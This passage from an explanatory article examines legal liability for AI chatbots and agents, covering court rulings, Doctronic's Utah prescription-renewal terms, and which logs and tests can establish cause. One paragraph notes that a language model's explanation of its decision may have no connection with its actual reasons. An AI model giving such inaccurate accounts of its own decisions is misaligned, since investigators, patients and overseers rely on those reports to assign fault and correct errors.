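Courts have begun to consider related questions, mostly in cases about simpler systems. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

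In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that software used by many employers rejected him because of his age, among other reasons. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the supplier could be sued as the employers' agent in the legal sense, because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 she let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants. She has not decided whether the software discriminated.

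In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her son's death. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her to pursue claims based on defects in the app's design, and to pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The companies later agreed to settle, so no court decided whether they were liable. These rulings suggest that a supplier may be sued along with the deploying firm, but the case did not involve an agent that moved money or prescribed a drug.

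### Doctronic's terms and the patient's remedies

Utah's prescription pilot shows how contracts can change what a victim recovers. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reported that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. Doctronic's current *Terms of Service* no longer do so for renewals in Utah. The broad disclaimers apply only to the company's free AI tool, as does a liability cap, which is $200 for a free service.

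For the Utah renewals, Doctronic instead limits its total liability to whatever its professional and technology insurance covers. The terms do not state the amount, and Utah's agreement with the company sets no minimum. If the limit were $1 million and one fault injured ten patients who each lost $500,000, they would share $1 million for $5 million in losses. The limit applies only as far as the law permits, and a court might refuse to enforce it in a case of medical negligence.

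Patients also agree to take most disputes to individual arbitration instead of court, and give up the right to join a class action. They can opt out by writing to the company within 30 days. Arbitration can be quicker than a lawsuit, but it is usually private, so other patients and regulators may not learn of a repeated fault. Without class actions, people with small losses may not find it worthwhile to claim. Both effects reduce the share of the harm the company expects to pay for.

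Doctronic's signed agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy provides that it does not prevent an injured patient or third party from seeking any available legal remedy. The state's waiver therefore does not take away patients' rights, but the agreement does not forbid Doctronic from limiting those rights in its own terms. Doctronic must also cover any claims against the state agencies that arise from the pilot.

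Doctronic's terms make a licensed physician the named prescriber for every renewal, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal", and treat each renewal as that physician's practice of medicine. An injured patient therefore has a professional to sue. But the state has agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being named, and in the later phases most named physicians will not have seen the renewal. The physician's insurer may compensate the patient, but only Doctronic can fix the system.

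It is uncertain how a court would divide responsibility between them. Michelle Mello, the Stanford scholar who criticised the pilot's evidence, said courts had not worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (June 2026), which quoted her, also reported that Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI.

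Some legal duties apply regardless of what the contracts provide. Under Utah's AI law, a business that breaks consumer protection rules cannot escape liability by blaming generative AI, according to the law firm Davis Polk. University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal* summarises an article on whether AI prescribing could count as "misbranding", because federal law requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe. Misbranding can carry civil or criminal penalties.

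### What records can and cannot prove

Every rule that depends on fault also depends on records. In the loan example, a court would need several kinds:

| Question | Record that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| What could the agent do? | The permissions and limits in force that day |
| Which system acted? | The model version, instructions and settings |
| What information did it have? | The application and the income tool's full reply |
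| Why did the check allow the loan? | The rule, the figures it used and the result |
| Did a person take part? | What the reviewer saw, for how long, and what they decided |
| What did each company already know? | Test results, complaints and warnings from suppliers |

Investigators can answer most of these questions from the agent's log, but not the last one, which often determines whether a company was negligent. If the tool provider had warned the lender about gifts two months earlier, the lender would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the mistake. If the provider had known about the problem but had not told the lender, the lender would have a good claim against the provider.

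Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring can also hurt a firm because it creates evidence that the firm knew about a problem, whereas a firm that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. A single finding of bias could expose a bank to liability under financial, data protection and AI law. The law can counter this incentive to monitor less by requiring a minimum set of records and treating missing ones as evidence against the firm. The EU's product liability directive partly does this, since a court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to produce.

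The records also have to last for as long as someone can bring a claim. The EU's AI Act will require firms that use high-risk systems, including credit scoring, to keep the systems' logs for at least six months, but in England the usual time limit for negligence or breach of contract claims is six years. The firm should also store a copy of the log, or at least a hash of each entry, with an outside party, because it could otherwise alter the log before a dispute.

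Even a complete log does not show why a model acted as it did. A language model can produce a plausible explanation of its decision, but Reed and colleagues warn that the explanation need not have any connection with the truth. Doctronic's agreement with Utah requires it to log every decision point, which the company promised would ensure "full traceability of the clinical reasoning process". The log can show that the AI asked about dizziness and then renewed the drug, but it cannot establish that the answer was the reason for the renewal.

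The patient may also have trouble obtaining such records, because the agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from a state duty to make medical records available to telehealth patients. Other laws may still entitle patients to them.

An investigator can often find the cause by rerunning the case, without relying on the model's explanation. Suppose the lender runs the same version of the agent on the borrower's application 100 times with the wrong income and 100 times with the correct one, leaving out the 10% check so that only the model decides. If the agent arranges the loan 96 times with the wrong income and four times with the correct one, the wrong figure very probably caused the decision. Further runs with the confidence score changed from low to high would show whether the tool's warning affected the model's decision.

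This test requires the original model, and developers regularly withdraw old versions. A lender that rents its model should have a contract that keeps each version available for investigations for as long as borrowers can sue. If the developer refuses, the lender can run the test on a sample of loans before the version disappears, but it will not know which of those loans will later lead to a claim.
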